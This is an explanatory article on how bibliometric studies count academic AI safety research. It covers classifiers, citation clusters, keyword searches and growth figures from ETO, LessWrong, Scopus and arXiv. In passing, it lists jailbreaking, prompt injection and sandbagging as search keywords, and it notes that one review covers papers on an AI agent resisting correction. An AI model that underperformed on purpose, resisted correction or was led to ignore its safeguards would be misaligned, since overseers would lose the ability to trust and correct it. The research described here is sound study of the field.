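# Counting academic AI safety research after 2022: the bibliometric evidence

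## What is counted, and how

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Nobody keeps a register of it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading paper repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs. Counting safety research therefore requires searching a larger literature and deciding what to include.

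Bibliometrics measures research by counting publications and recording who wrote them, where the authors work and who cites them. Several groups have applied it to AI safety, and their estimates of recent growth range from a few-fold to more than a hundredfold. Much of that difference comes from choices the groups made before they labelled any papers.

### The parts of a count

Each study counts papers from a fixed set, called a corpus. One of the largest is ETO's Merged Academic Corpus, which, according to its *Documentation*, contains over 280 million scholarly articles from every discipline, including working papers and preprints (papers that authors post online before, or without, peer review). ETO narrows this to English-language articles on AI. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro) starts from a far smaller corpus of 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning,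 language processing and AI ethics accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025.

The choice of corpus also determines which year a paper is counted in. ETO merges duplicate versions of an article and keeps the earliest date, so it counts a paper that went online in December 2022 and appeared at a conference in 2023 as a 2022 paper. A count based on conference proceedings would put it in 2023. Databases take time to add new articles, and ETO warns that its latest years are incomplete, so growth figures that end in those years are too low.

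Each study then has to define safety and apply that definition to each paper. People can read a few thousand abstracts but not hundreds of thousands, so the studies rely on keyword lists, classifiers trained on human-labelled examples, language models that follow written instructions, or research clusters (groups of papers that cite one another or use similar language). Some studies combine these methods. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) filters conference papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then uses a language model to judge the papers that pass. Silva's models and ETO's human annotators worked only from titles and abstracts, so both would probably miss a paper that discusses safety only in its later pages.

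The last part is the denominator, the number of all papers in the corpus that year. AI conferences have grown so fast that a count without a denominator can be misleading. Silva's ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so the number of papers on a topic would have nearly tripled even if its share stayed the same.

### Counts, shares and rates of growth

The count is the number of safety papers in a year. The share is that number divided by all papers in the corpus that year. An invented example shows how the same data can yield different growth figures.

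| | First year | Five years later | Percentage growth | Multiple | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers (count) | 100 | 400 | 300% | 4 | about 32% |
| All papers (denominator) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100% | 2 | about 15% |
| Safety share | 1% | 2% | 100% | 2 | about 15% |

Percentage growth compares the increase with the starting value: 300 extra papers are 300% of the original 100. The multiple compares the end with the start, so 300% growth is a fourfold rise and not a threefold one. The yearly rate is the constant rate that, compounded five times, turns 100 into 400:

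(400 ÷ 100)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.32

Dividing 300% by five gives an annual growth rate of 60%, which is wrong, since growing 60% a year for five years would produce more than 1,000 papers. There are five yearly steps from 2018 to 2023, although the period covers six calendar years. The share in the example doubles, but the increase sounds much smaller when reported as one percentage point.

Published growth figures use different units. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives growth of 312% from 2018 to 2023, a little over fourfold. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong about papers at three large machine learning conferences, gives a 25-fold rise from 2019 to 2026. The yearly rates are much closer, at about 33% and 58%. They still aren't directly comparable, because ETO's figure is for the number of safety papers and the LessWrong figure is for their share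 of all papers. The number of safety papers in the LessWrong data rose more than a hundredfold over the same years.

A few papers can also change a multiple substantially when the starting number is small. The LessWrong series begins with nine safety papers in 2019. If the language model had labelled three more papers "safety" that year, every multiple measured from 2019 would be a quarter smaller.

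### Errors in the labels

Any method of labelling papers by topic will include some that are not about safety and miss some that are. Precision is the fraction of papers labelled "safety" that are about safety. Recall is the fraction of safety papers that get the label.

Take 1,000 papers, of which 100 are about safety. A classifier flags 110, and 80 of those are right. Its precision is 80 ÷ 110, or 73%, and its recall is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%. (These are close to the values ETO reports for its own classifier, 73.1% and 79.8%.) The total of 110 lies only 10% above the truth, even though the classifier wrongly included 30 papers and missed 20. The two errors partly cancel:

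labelled count = true count × recall ÷ precision

If precision and recall stay constant from year to year, the growth multiple is correct even when every yearly count is wrong. But there is little reason to expect them to stay constant, because researchers adopt new terms, and a classifier trained on the old ones may lose recall.

The rarity of safety papers distorts counts more. The classifier in the example wrongly flagged 30 of the 900 papers on other subjects, about 3.3%. In a corpus of 10,000 papers with 100 on safety, the same error rates would lead it to flag 80 safety papers and 330 others, and its precision would drop from 73% to about 20%. If the number of safety papers then rose to 400 while the corpus stayed the same size, the flagged total would rise from 410 to 640, so a fourfold increase would look like an increase of 1.6 times. Precision measured on a test set rich in safety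 papers is therefore a poor guide to how the same classifier performs on a whole literature.

Precision and recall assume that somebody knows the right answer. For a topic with blurred edges, researchers often measure instead how far two labellers agree, and some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two people's labels agree beyond what chance would produce. Zero means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement; by a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. Suppose two people label 100 papers and each marks 80 of them "safety". If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68% of papers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. If each had marked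 only half the papers "safety", chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68.

In Silva's study, two language models labelled each paper that had passed a first screening by whether safety or ethics was a main purpose. Their labels matched 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46 because 77% of the papers got a "yes". ETO reports 75% raw agreement between human annotators on 256 articles. That would be a kappa of 0.5 if the annotators had split the articles evenly between the two labels, and less if one label dominated. High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since two labellers can make the same mistake.

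### Work whose status is in dispute

Some papers, such as those testing whether a chatbot will help build a weapon, are about safety by any definition. The disagreements are over whether to count a handful of neighbouring subjects, several of them large.

Fairness researchers study whether AI systems treat groups of people unequally, such as whether a face-analysis program makes more errors on some faces than on others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines privacy in its glossary as a person's right to control how others access or process data about them. Privacy researchers develop training methods that keep a model from revealing the records it learned from, and devise attacks that extract such records. Both subjects fall within AI ethics, the study of harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.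 Roytburg and Miller treat ethics and safety as separate research communities with different origins and few joint papers.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working on unusual, noisy or deliberately hostile inputs. An image classifier lacks robustness if it mistakes a slightly altered photograph of a stop sign for something else. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes robustness, which is about staying reliable in poor conditions, from safety, which is about not causing harm. It treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. On that account, whether a robustness paper is also a safety paper depends on what the system is for.

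Explainability and interpretability are harder to tell apart. Explainability usually means giving reasons for a particular output, such as which entries in a loan application led to a refusal. Interpretability is research on how a model arrives at its outputs, usually by studying its internal workings. The glossary definition in the *International AI Safety Report* covers both the inner workings and the reason for a given output, and many authors use the two words interchangeably. A labeller working from an abstract will often have to guess which term applies.

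Definitions of alignment vary, although it seems the safest case for inclusion. Bengio and colleagues define it in the *International AI Safety Report* as a property, the propensity of a system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define it as an activity, creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects the link with safety altogether, arguing from safety engineering that a system that does what its makers intended has met its requirements but can still be dangerous. None of the counts adopts that view. The term also complicates keyword searches, because "alignment" is the ordinary word for lining up two images.

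Two definitions of AI safety research recur in the counts. The broad definition, as ETO applies it, covers research on making any AI system do its intended job in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects, including work on robustness, explainability and bias. The frontier definition, which Silva uses, covers only research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Research on making a tumour detector work on blurry scans counts as safety research only under the broad definition.

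*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, proposes a simpler test: a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. It adds that many safety researchers would probably accept this wording, although in practice the field often treats some harm-reducing work as marginal or outside it.

Usage of the term "AI safety" has also changed during the years under study. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The Singapore document excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A researcher defining the term today is likely to define it more narrowly than one who did so in 2020, and then has to apply that definition to papers from both years.

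### What "academic" can mean

A paper can count as academic because a university researcher wrote it, because a peer-reviewed venue published it, or for both reasons. The two criteria overlap less than one might expect. A preprint that a doctoral student posts but never submits meets only the first, and a machine learning conference paper by a company team meets only the second.

Counts by venue usually leave out preprints. Roytburg and Miller give several reasons: nobody has reviewed these papers, many reappear in conference proceedings and would be counted twice, and there is no practical way to find every relevant one. Counting this way misses a considerable amount of AI safety work, because much of it appears only as preprints, workshop papers, company reports or blog posts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* therefore presents its figures as a measure of how far safety has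 entered mainstream AI research, not of the whole field.

Counting by author requires a rule for mixed teams. ETO classifies organisations as education, company, nonprofit, government or unknown. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the tool that publishes its figures, explains that an article with one author at a university in Texas and another at one in Tokyo counts once for each university. Adding up the universities' totals therefore counts such articles more than once. The LessWrong post also names one primary organisation per paper, the one presumed to have led the work, so a paper by university researchers with a single company co-author does not count as a company paper. The two rules can lead to quite different conclusions about who does safety research.

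### Why 2022 is the dividing line

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought language models to a mass public. A public argument about the dangers of AI followed in 2023, with a widely supported call for a moratorium on research and, in November, an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The governments attending declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. Silva also cites accounts that date the institutional rise of AI safety to 2023.

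ChatGPT's release in late 2022 makes that year a convenient end to the "before" period. Conference papers lag behind events by several months. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, takes submissions in spring for a meeting at the end of the year. Researchers had therefore submitted all of its 2022 papers well before ChatGPT appeared, and they began the work for most of its 2023 papers within a few months of the release. Any effect on conference proceedings would show mainly from 2024.

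The growth began before 2022. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field's literature, finds that annual publications increased from 2016 onwards and attributes part of the increase to the spread of deep learning. Most of the available series also start well before 2022. ETO's growth figure starts in 2018, the LessWrong series in 2019 and Silva's in 2020. The growth multiples reported for these series therefore include several years of growth that ChatGPT cannot have caused.

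## Classifiers and citation clusters across the whole literature

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has looked for AI safety research across the whole scientific literature. In 2022, two of its researchers found groups of papers that cite one another and kept the groups that were mainly about safety. CSET's ETO project later trained a classifier that labels every AI paper separately. In a few recent studies, other teams have grouped papers by the wording of their abstracts.

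### How a citation map forms clusters

Researchers who work on the same problem tend to cite one another. In a citation map each paper is a point and each citation is a link between two points. An algorithm divides the points into clusters so that many links run inside clusters and few run between them. The usual score for such a division is its modularity:

modularity = fraction of links inside clusters − fraction expected there by chance

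"By chance" means that each paper keeps its number of links but the links lead to random papers. For example, six papers could form two groups of three, with each paper linked to both others in its group and a single citation joining the groups. Six of the seven links, or 86%, are inside a group. By chance, 50% would be, so the modularity is 0.36. Putting all six papers in one cluster would give a modularity of zero, because every link would also be inside the cluster by chance.

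Nobody chooses the topics in advance. According to ETO, clusters often correspond to a subject, but some reflect a shared language or a circle of colleagues. Clustering involves random choices, so ETO runs it five times and keeps only links whose two papers landed in the same cluster in at least three runs. It then clusters the papers again using those links, breaks up clusters of fewer than 50 papers and moves their papers to the nearest remaining cluster.

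New papers have had little time to collect citations, and ETO leaves them out when it forms its clusters. It uses only papers that are over four years old and cite at least ten others, or that are more than 1,000 days old, cite at least one other paper and have been cited at least once. It then adds younger papers to the existing clusters. A subject that appeared last year therefore has no cluster of its own, and ETO counts its papers in the clusters of older subjects.

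CSET launched its Map of Science, a public display of these clusters, in October 2021. CSET (2023) reported over 85,000 of them. According to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, some clusters mixed unrelated subjects because one article happened to cite another. ETO now groups articles by similarity of wording as well as citations, which produces nearly 92,000 clusters. These do not match the old ones, so comparing a cluster's size before and after the change would not measure growth.

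### The 2022 brief

Toner and Acharya (2022) used an early version of the map in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* to find technical work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback, instead of maximising a score that a programmer specified.

Toner and Acharya began with keywords such as "adversarial example", "transparency" and "inverse reinforcement learning", and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and narrowed the list to 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped those in which fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

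| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |

Each estimate has a margin of 10 percentage points. The reward-learning figures are even less certain, because the brief's main text gives 81% and 62% for two clusters but its appendix gives 56% and 59%. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated relevance yields between 12,400 and 12,700 safety papers, so at least a sixth of the papers in these "safety" clusters were probably not about safety.

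One cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail), made up 29% of the total. The robustness clusters were nearly empty before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017. Interpretability research also grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, with European Union researchers close behind Americans. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law, which some lawyers read as granting a right to an explanation, may have encouraged that work. Reward learning grew more steadily. Toner and Acharya found it an awkward fit with safety because many of its papers aimed to make robots more responsive to their users.

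The eight clusters held about 0.8% of the 1.9 million papers in clusters mostly about AI, and Toner and Acharya concluded that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research. Their method misses safety papers scattered through other clusters. They dropped a cluster of 548 papers on language processing because only about 16% seemed relevant, although some of those papers studied how models represent language internally. They also excluded a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI from the total because it was mostly not technical. One of its most-cited papers was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out research problems for the field in 2016.

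The brief is a poor baseline for measuring growth since 2022. CSET redrew the map in August 2021, before the brief came out, so the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Toner and Acharya list the closest replacement for each, but the replacements do not contain the same papers.

### How ETO trained its classifier

A classifier doesn't depend on a paper's position in the citation network. ETO's staff wrote a definition of safety research and revised it after trying it on real articles. They then gathered articles that might qualify from the AI literature and from safety-related conferences, workshops and repositories, and labelled 2,806 of them.

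ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to these and used a technique called weak supervision. Staff wrote simple rules, known as labelling functions, that each vote on whether an article is about safety. A hypothetical rule might vote "safety" whenever an abstract mentions adversarial examples. ETO tested the rules on a development set, 15% of the data, and kept the 83 with a precision of at least 74%. Of these, 69 were based on particular words, text patterns, venues or publication dates, and 14 on groupings of articles with similar vocabulary. About five rules voted on a typical article, and the votes conflicted on roughly a tenth of the articles.

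Software combined the votes into a provisional "weak" label for each article. ETO trained a logistic regression model on these labels to estimate the probability that an article is about safety. It tested the model on articles that staff had labelled, then ran it on every English-language AI article in its corpus.

ETO's test gave the precision of 73.1% and recall of 79.8% already mentioned. It also produced F1 scores, which combine the two measures:

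F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score was 76.3% for safety articles, and the average of the scores for safety and other articles was 82.5%. These figures imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety and that the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. Across all AI research, it flags only about 2% of articles, so the non-safety articles in the test must have been much harder to tell apart from safety research than ordinary AI papers are. Even so, if the model wrongly flagged just 1% of ordinary AI papers, about half of the articles in ETO's safety total would not be about safety.

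#### Publication year as a clue

ETO says its rules use publication year as one of their signals, which could be a serious flaw in a study of growth. A rule that favors the label "safety" for recent articles, or "not safety" for old ones, could make the trained model better at finding new safety papers than old ones, or more likely to mislabel new papers on other subjects as safety research.

Suppose the true number of safety papers rose 200% in five years, from 1,000 to 3,000. If the classifier's precision stayed at 73% while its recall rose from 70% to 85%, its count would rise 264%, from 959 to 3,493.

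ETO's documentation doesn't show whether anything like this happened. It lists "time interval matches" among the 69 rules but doesn't give the intervals or the direction of the votes. It is also unclear whether the final model uses the year itself or only an article's text. Any effect would probably be small, because a typical article gets five votes, so a year rule would seldom have decided a label alone, and a rule that only excluded very old articles would not affect growth since 2017. ETO could settle this by publishing precision and recall for each year, but it reports one figure for all years together.

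### Three editions of the count

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023. In 2026 ETO updated its Research Almanac to cover 2019 to 2024. The total and growth in the table for that period are estimates from the Almanac's country data.

| Period | Safety articles | Growth | Yearly rate | US share | China share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
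| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | 33% | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (estimate) | about 160% (ten countries, estimate) | 21% | 21% | 12% |

The published country shares imply a world total of between about 55,000 and 57,500 articles for 2019–2024. ETO lists 11,829 articles with American authors as 21% of that total and 6,772 with Chinese authors as 12%. The range allows for rounding in the shares of all ten leading countries.

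The growth estimate is much weaker. ETO gives each country's six-year total and its growth. If each country's output grew at a constant rate, the ten countries together went from about 3,200 articles in 2019 to 8,300 in 2024, an increase of about 160%. That sum counts international papers more than once and leaves out smaller countries and articles with no known country. For the world figure to have stayed near 312%, the number of articles outside the ten would have to have grown seven- to ninefold. That seems unlikely, though a surge of articles without country data could produce it. The lower figure doesn't prove that safety research slowed, because ETO changed its data sources between editions and its 2024 data were probably the least complete.

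ETO reports an especially big jump in 2023, yet its five-year growth figure barely changed between the first two editions. Moving the five-year period forward a year adds the rise from 2022 to 2023 and drops the rise from 2017 to 2018. If the five-year multiple stayed the same and ETO did not revise the older counts, those two rises must have been about equal in percentage terms. The totals are more consistent with a jump. Steady growth of 33% a year would have raised the total from 30,000 articles to about 40,000, but ETO found 45,000. Some of the extra 5,000 may be older articles that reached the databases late.

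Interpreting these totals also requires knowing what the classifier picks up. The prominent safety clusters that ETO listed with its first edition covered data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Most of this work applies to any AI system, as ETO intended when it defined safety broadly.

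#### The steady 2%

The first two editions both put safety at about 2% of AI research. ETO attributes this to growth in AI research as a whole. That is correct, but the share may still have changed, because "about 2%" could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and each edition's figure pools six years, five of which appear in both.

If safety research grew by 312% in five years while AI research doubled, safety's yearly share could have risen from 1.3% to 2.6% and still averaged 2% over the period. Moving the period forward a year at the same growth rates would raise the average only to 2.3%, which still rounds to 2%.

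ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10% of English-language AI research in 2019–2024, which implies a total of about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be about 2.8%, but the figures are too coarsely rounded to tell whether the share really rose.

### Growth by country

Within the 2019–2024 edition, American output grew far more slowly than that of the other leading countries.

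| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Yearly rate | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 11% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 36% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 19% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 17% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 74% | 13.0 |

India's annual output rose nearly sixteenfold, but from a small base. If growth was constant, its total implies about 65 articles in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2024. Most of its articles are therefore recent, which partly explains why they have few citations. ETO also counts the articles that rank among the most-cited tenth of their publication year, which allows a fairer comparison. About 14% of American and Chinese articles rank that high, compared with 4% of Indian ones.

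American research also grew slowly outside AI safety. ETO found that research on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, grew 28% in the United States and 268% in China over the same years.

The fall in the American share from 40% to 30% to 21% is harder to interpret. Much of the drop from 30% to 21% must come from changes in the data. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles for 2018–2023, but the count for 2019–2024 is 11,829. The later period replaces 2018 with 2024, so the count should have risen, because American output was growing.

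ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes two revisions that could have lowered the American count. ETO rebuilt its system for identifying authors' organisations, adding more than 3.5 million country affiliations and correcting others, and warned that some counts had fallen as a result. It also removed data from Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications. A 7% cut would have left about 12,500 American articles, so the removal can't account for the whole drop.

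Missing affiliations also lower every country's share, because ETO includes articles of unknown origin in the world total but not in any country's count. If the proportion of such articles changed between editions, the American share would have changed even without any shift in who wrote the papers. This may help explain why China's share stayed at 12% in all three editions despite its rapid growth.

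Some of the decline in the American share is real, though. The country growth rates in the 2019–2024 edition all come from one version of the data, and output at least doubled in every one of the ten leading countries except the United States. Under the same constant-rate assumption as before, the American share of the ten countries' combined output fell from nearly half in 2019 to about 30% in 2024.

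### Clusters made from text

Grouping papers by their wording avoids waiting for citations to accumulate. A language model converts each title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. A clustering program then finds dense groups of papers with similar embeddings.

*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences into more than 300 topics this way. It reports that safety and robustness topics had the steepest growth curves between 2020 and 2025, in both publications and citations, though the text doesn't quantify the rise. Papers on preference alignment, which trains models on people's choices between possible answers, passed 200 a year by 2025.

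The start of Xue and colleagues' series is unreliable. It includes only 264 papers for 2020 from five machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts 3,665 papers at those three alone that year. Because of this undercount, any topic popular at these conferences would seem to surge in 2021. The data for 2025 are also incomplete, which makes recent growth look smaller.

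Khanbayov and Kurban reach a different result for robustness. They took key phrases from 80,814 papers at five conferences between 2017 and 2025 and matched them to a fixed vocabulary, without forming clusters. Robustness grew modestly and unevenly, and declined relative to other topics. Interpretability peaked between 2023 and 2025 at 4.4 times its 2022 count, while the five conferences together grew by a factor of 2.3 from 2022 to 2025. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, rose from 13 papers in 2023 to 100 in 2025, still only about 0.5% of the papers accepted that year.

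The two results on robustness can both be right, because Xue and colleagues describe safety and robustness topics together, while Khanbayov and Kurban track "robustness" as a separate label. A paper on tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards would fit a safety topic even if its authors never used the word "robustness".

*LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found that machine learning preprints on a topic connected with adversarial attacks rose sharply in late 2023. The share of papers on the limits of alignment also rose before levelling off, while the share on social topics fell after the second quarter of 2023. Before that quarter, most topics had fewer than 25 papers at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, so the early trends are based on few papers.

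Some work that a broad definition of AI safety might include has shrunk. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) divided the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 by the number in 2019–2021. The ratio for language models was 2.39, but the theory of fairness was among the five topics that declined most steeply, all of them in machine learning.

Text clusters also have blurred boundaries. *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, an earlier analysis of writing on alignment, found forum posts and preprints spread along a continuum, with older texts towards one end and newer ones towards the other. It divided them into five clusters, a number chosen by rule of thumb. Because vocabulary changes over time, a cluster that seems to be a fast-growing topic may partly be an old topic in newer language. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which maps the abstracts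 of papers on AI ethics and AI safety, warns that generative AI may be making scientific prose more uniform. A clustering program could then place papers from the two fields increasingly close together even if their subjects had not converged.

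## Keyword counts in preprints, journals and conference proceedings

To count papers by keyword, a researcher chooses words or phrases, searches a database for papers that contain them and adds up the results for each year. The method takes few resources and doesn't need a citation map or a trained classifier, and anyone with access to the same database can repeat it. But the totals depend heavily on the database and the words. For 2024, one search for AI safety papers found 198 and another found 2,191.

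### How a search works and where it fails

Most searches cover a paper's title, abstract and keywords, but not its full text. Joining terms with OR widens a search, while AND narrows it. A wildcard stands for any ending, so one term can cover "align", "aligned" and "alignment". Quotation marks limit a search to the exact phrase, so a search for "AI safety" in quotation marks misses an abstract that mentions only "the safety of AI systems".

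Many useful search terms have several meanings. "Bias" can mean a systematic error in a statistical estimate, a constant that each unit in a neural network adds to its input, or discrimination. A search for "bias" alone returns papers on all three.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that traces the field through events, grants and preprints, describes the same problem with "interpretability". The bare word matched so much ordinary machine learning work that removing it from the query reduced the count severalfold. Another query, meant to find work on truthful models, returned mostly papers on factual errors by language models, and the author excluded it from the field's total.

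Longer phrases are more precise. When Toner and Acharya searched for safety clusters, they excluded terms they considered too broad. Roytburg and Miller listed "gender bias" and "algorithmic bias", but not "bias" alone. This lowers recall, since a paper about software that rejects women's job applications may contain neither phrase.

Changes in vocabulary can also distort keyword counts. Work on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of idealised agents, goes back at least to 2013, but according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the phrase barely appears before 2024 on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research. Counting the phrase would therefore put the start of the field at around 2024, about when its leading institute gave up technical research.

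Conversely, counts of "AI safety" will understate later work if researchers follow two government institutes in dropping the word "safety". In 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart also dropped "Safety" from its name.

Either kind of change alters the share of relevant papers a keyword list finds, which distorts measured growth. Lists written today probably exaggerate growth because people compile them from recent papers. Roytburg and Miller's list includes "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), "prompt injection" and "sandbagging", terms few AI researchers used before chatbots became common.

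### Journals and proceedings

An early quantitative study, *AI safety* (2020), searched Google Scholar and two commercial databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers from 1985 to 2019. It used a query for each topic, adjusted until about 90% of the results were relevant. One way to reach such high precision is to drop every doubtful term, so recall may have been low. The study is useful mainly as history, because its yearly numbers were published only as charts and its data end three years before ChatGPT.

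*AI Safety for Everyone* used a much wider search. Its query combined terms for AI or machine learning with any word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Papers also had to contain a word related to a stage of a system's life cycle, but that list included "model", "system" and words beginning with "data", and nearly all AI abstracts contain at least one of these.

The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, returned 2,666 papers from Scopus and Web of Science. The authors found another 117 by looking for papers related to 11 influential works. They then screened titles and abstracts, read the full texts of those that remained and kept 383 papers, or 14%. They rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a need for safe AI or were useful only for one narrow application.

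Even 2,666 papers is surprisingly few for such a broad query. ETO's classifier labelled about 45,000 papers as safety research for 2018–2023 alone, and a search for machine learning papers containing "robust" should find more than that. The search probably had some further limit, so the review's 383 papers are better treated as a sample for close reading than as a measure of the field's size. The largest group deals with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour such as an AI agent resisting correction. The review charts its papers by year but doesn't give the numbers, and the series stops less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

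In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus for just two phrases, "AI safety" and "safe AI", and analysed 608 documents dated up to 20 June 2025. The number of documents per year rose 4.4-fold, from 45 in 2022 to 198 in 2024.

The growth in this tiny Scopus set resembles ETO's for some periods. From 2018 to 2023 the Scopus count rose 4.5-fold, from 19 to 86, while ETO reported a little over fourfold growth. Scopus totaled 266 for those six years and ETO about 45,000. The match in growth is partly luck, because moving the Scopus period forward by one year raises the multiple to 6.4.

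A search for the phrase "AI safety" finds people who use that label. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote 25 of the 608 documents, as many as the University of Oxford. Only 17 came from the proceedings of NeurIPS, whereas *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to identify 370 safety papers in 2024 alone at NeurIPS and two similar conferences. Chinese authors contributed to 8% of the Scopus documents, compared with 12% of ETO's, perhaps because fewer of them describe robustness work as "AI safety".

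More authors may also have adopted the label after 2022, and the data from Azmi and colleagues cannot separate this effect from growth in research. If the number of safety papers had doubled between 2022 and 2024 while the proportion using either phrase rose from 10% to 22%, the search would show the same 4.4-fold increase that they found.

There is also some doubt about how they chose the documents. They say they selected the 608 most cited publications. If Scopus returned more than 608, this would have favoured older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, and the true growth would be higher than they reported. The set also includes 28 notes, editorials, conference reviews and similar items that are not research papers.

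### Preprints on arXiv

A preprint count can include a paper months before a conference or journal publishes it, whether or not the paper has been reviewed. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts arXiv papers by submission date, using one query that joins many safety phrases with OR, so a paper that matches several phrases counts once.

| Year | Scopus, two phrases | Change | arXiv, combined query | Change |
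|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 47 | | 351 | |
| 2022 | 45 | −4% | 427 | +22% |
| 2023 | 86 | +91% | 890 | +108% |
| 2024 | 198 | +130% | 2,191 | +146% |
| 2025 | 120 (to 20 June) | | 3,813 | +74% |

The arXiv search found eleven times as many papers from 2024 as the Scopus search, but growth from 2022 to 2024 was similar, at 5.1-fold for arXiv and 4.4-fold for Scopus. Both counts roughly doubled in 2023 and grew fastest in 2024. Preprints should respond to events sooner than journals and proceedings, but yearly totals are probably too coarse to show a lead of a few months.

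The arXiv count rose 8.9-fold from 2022 to 2025. The series doesn't include the total number of AI preprints each year, but the number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose about 2.5-fold over the same period. If AI preprints grew at that rate, safety's share of them rose about 3.6-fold.

Some of the counted work may no longer be safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies now use it and related methods as a standard step in building chatbots. The post's query for these methods found 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. If the combined query picked up all of these papers, removing them would reduce its growth over those four years from 10.9-fold to 6.2-fold.

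The author also warns that the queries for single topics grew wider during the project, and that much of the apparent jump in those counts came from the added synonyms. The author reran the final queries for every year, which avoids comparing a narrow search of old papers with a wide search of new ones. This does not help if most of the added synonyms were coined recently.

Adding up counts for separate topics also counts some papers twice. For example, a paper on steering a model through its internal activations can match both the query for that technique and the one for interpretability. The combined query avoids this double counting. Adding arXiv papers to conference papers would reintroduce it, and matching titles would not catch every duplicate. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that the titles of 45 ICML 2026 papers changed substantially between the first and final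 versions.

Changes in posting habits can also raise preprint counts. If researchers in a subject write 1,000 papers every year but post 50% of them on arXiv in one year and 80% a few years later, the preprint count rises by 60% even though they are writing no more papers. The effect could differ between subjects, so dividing by the total number of AI preprints might not remove it.

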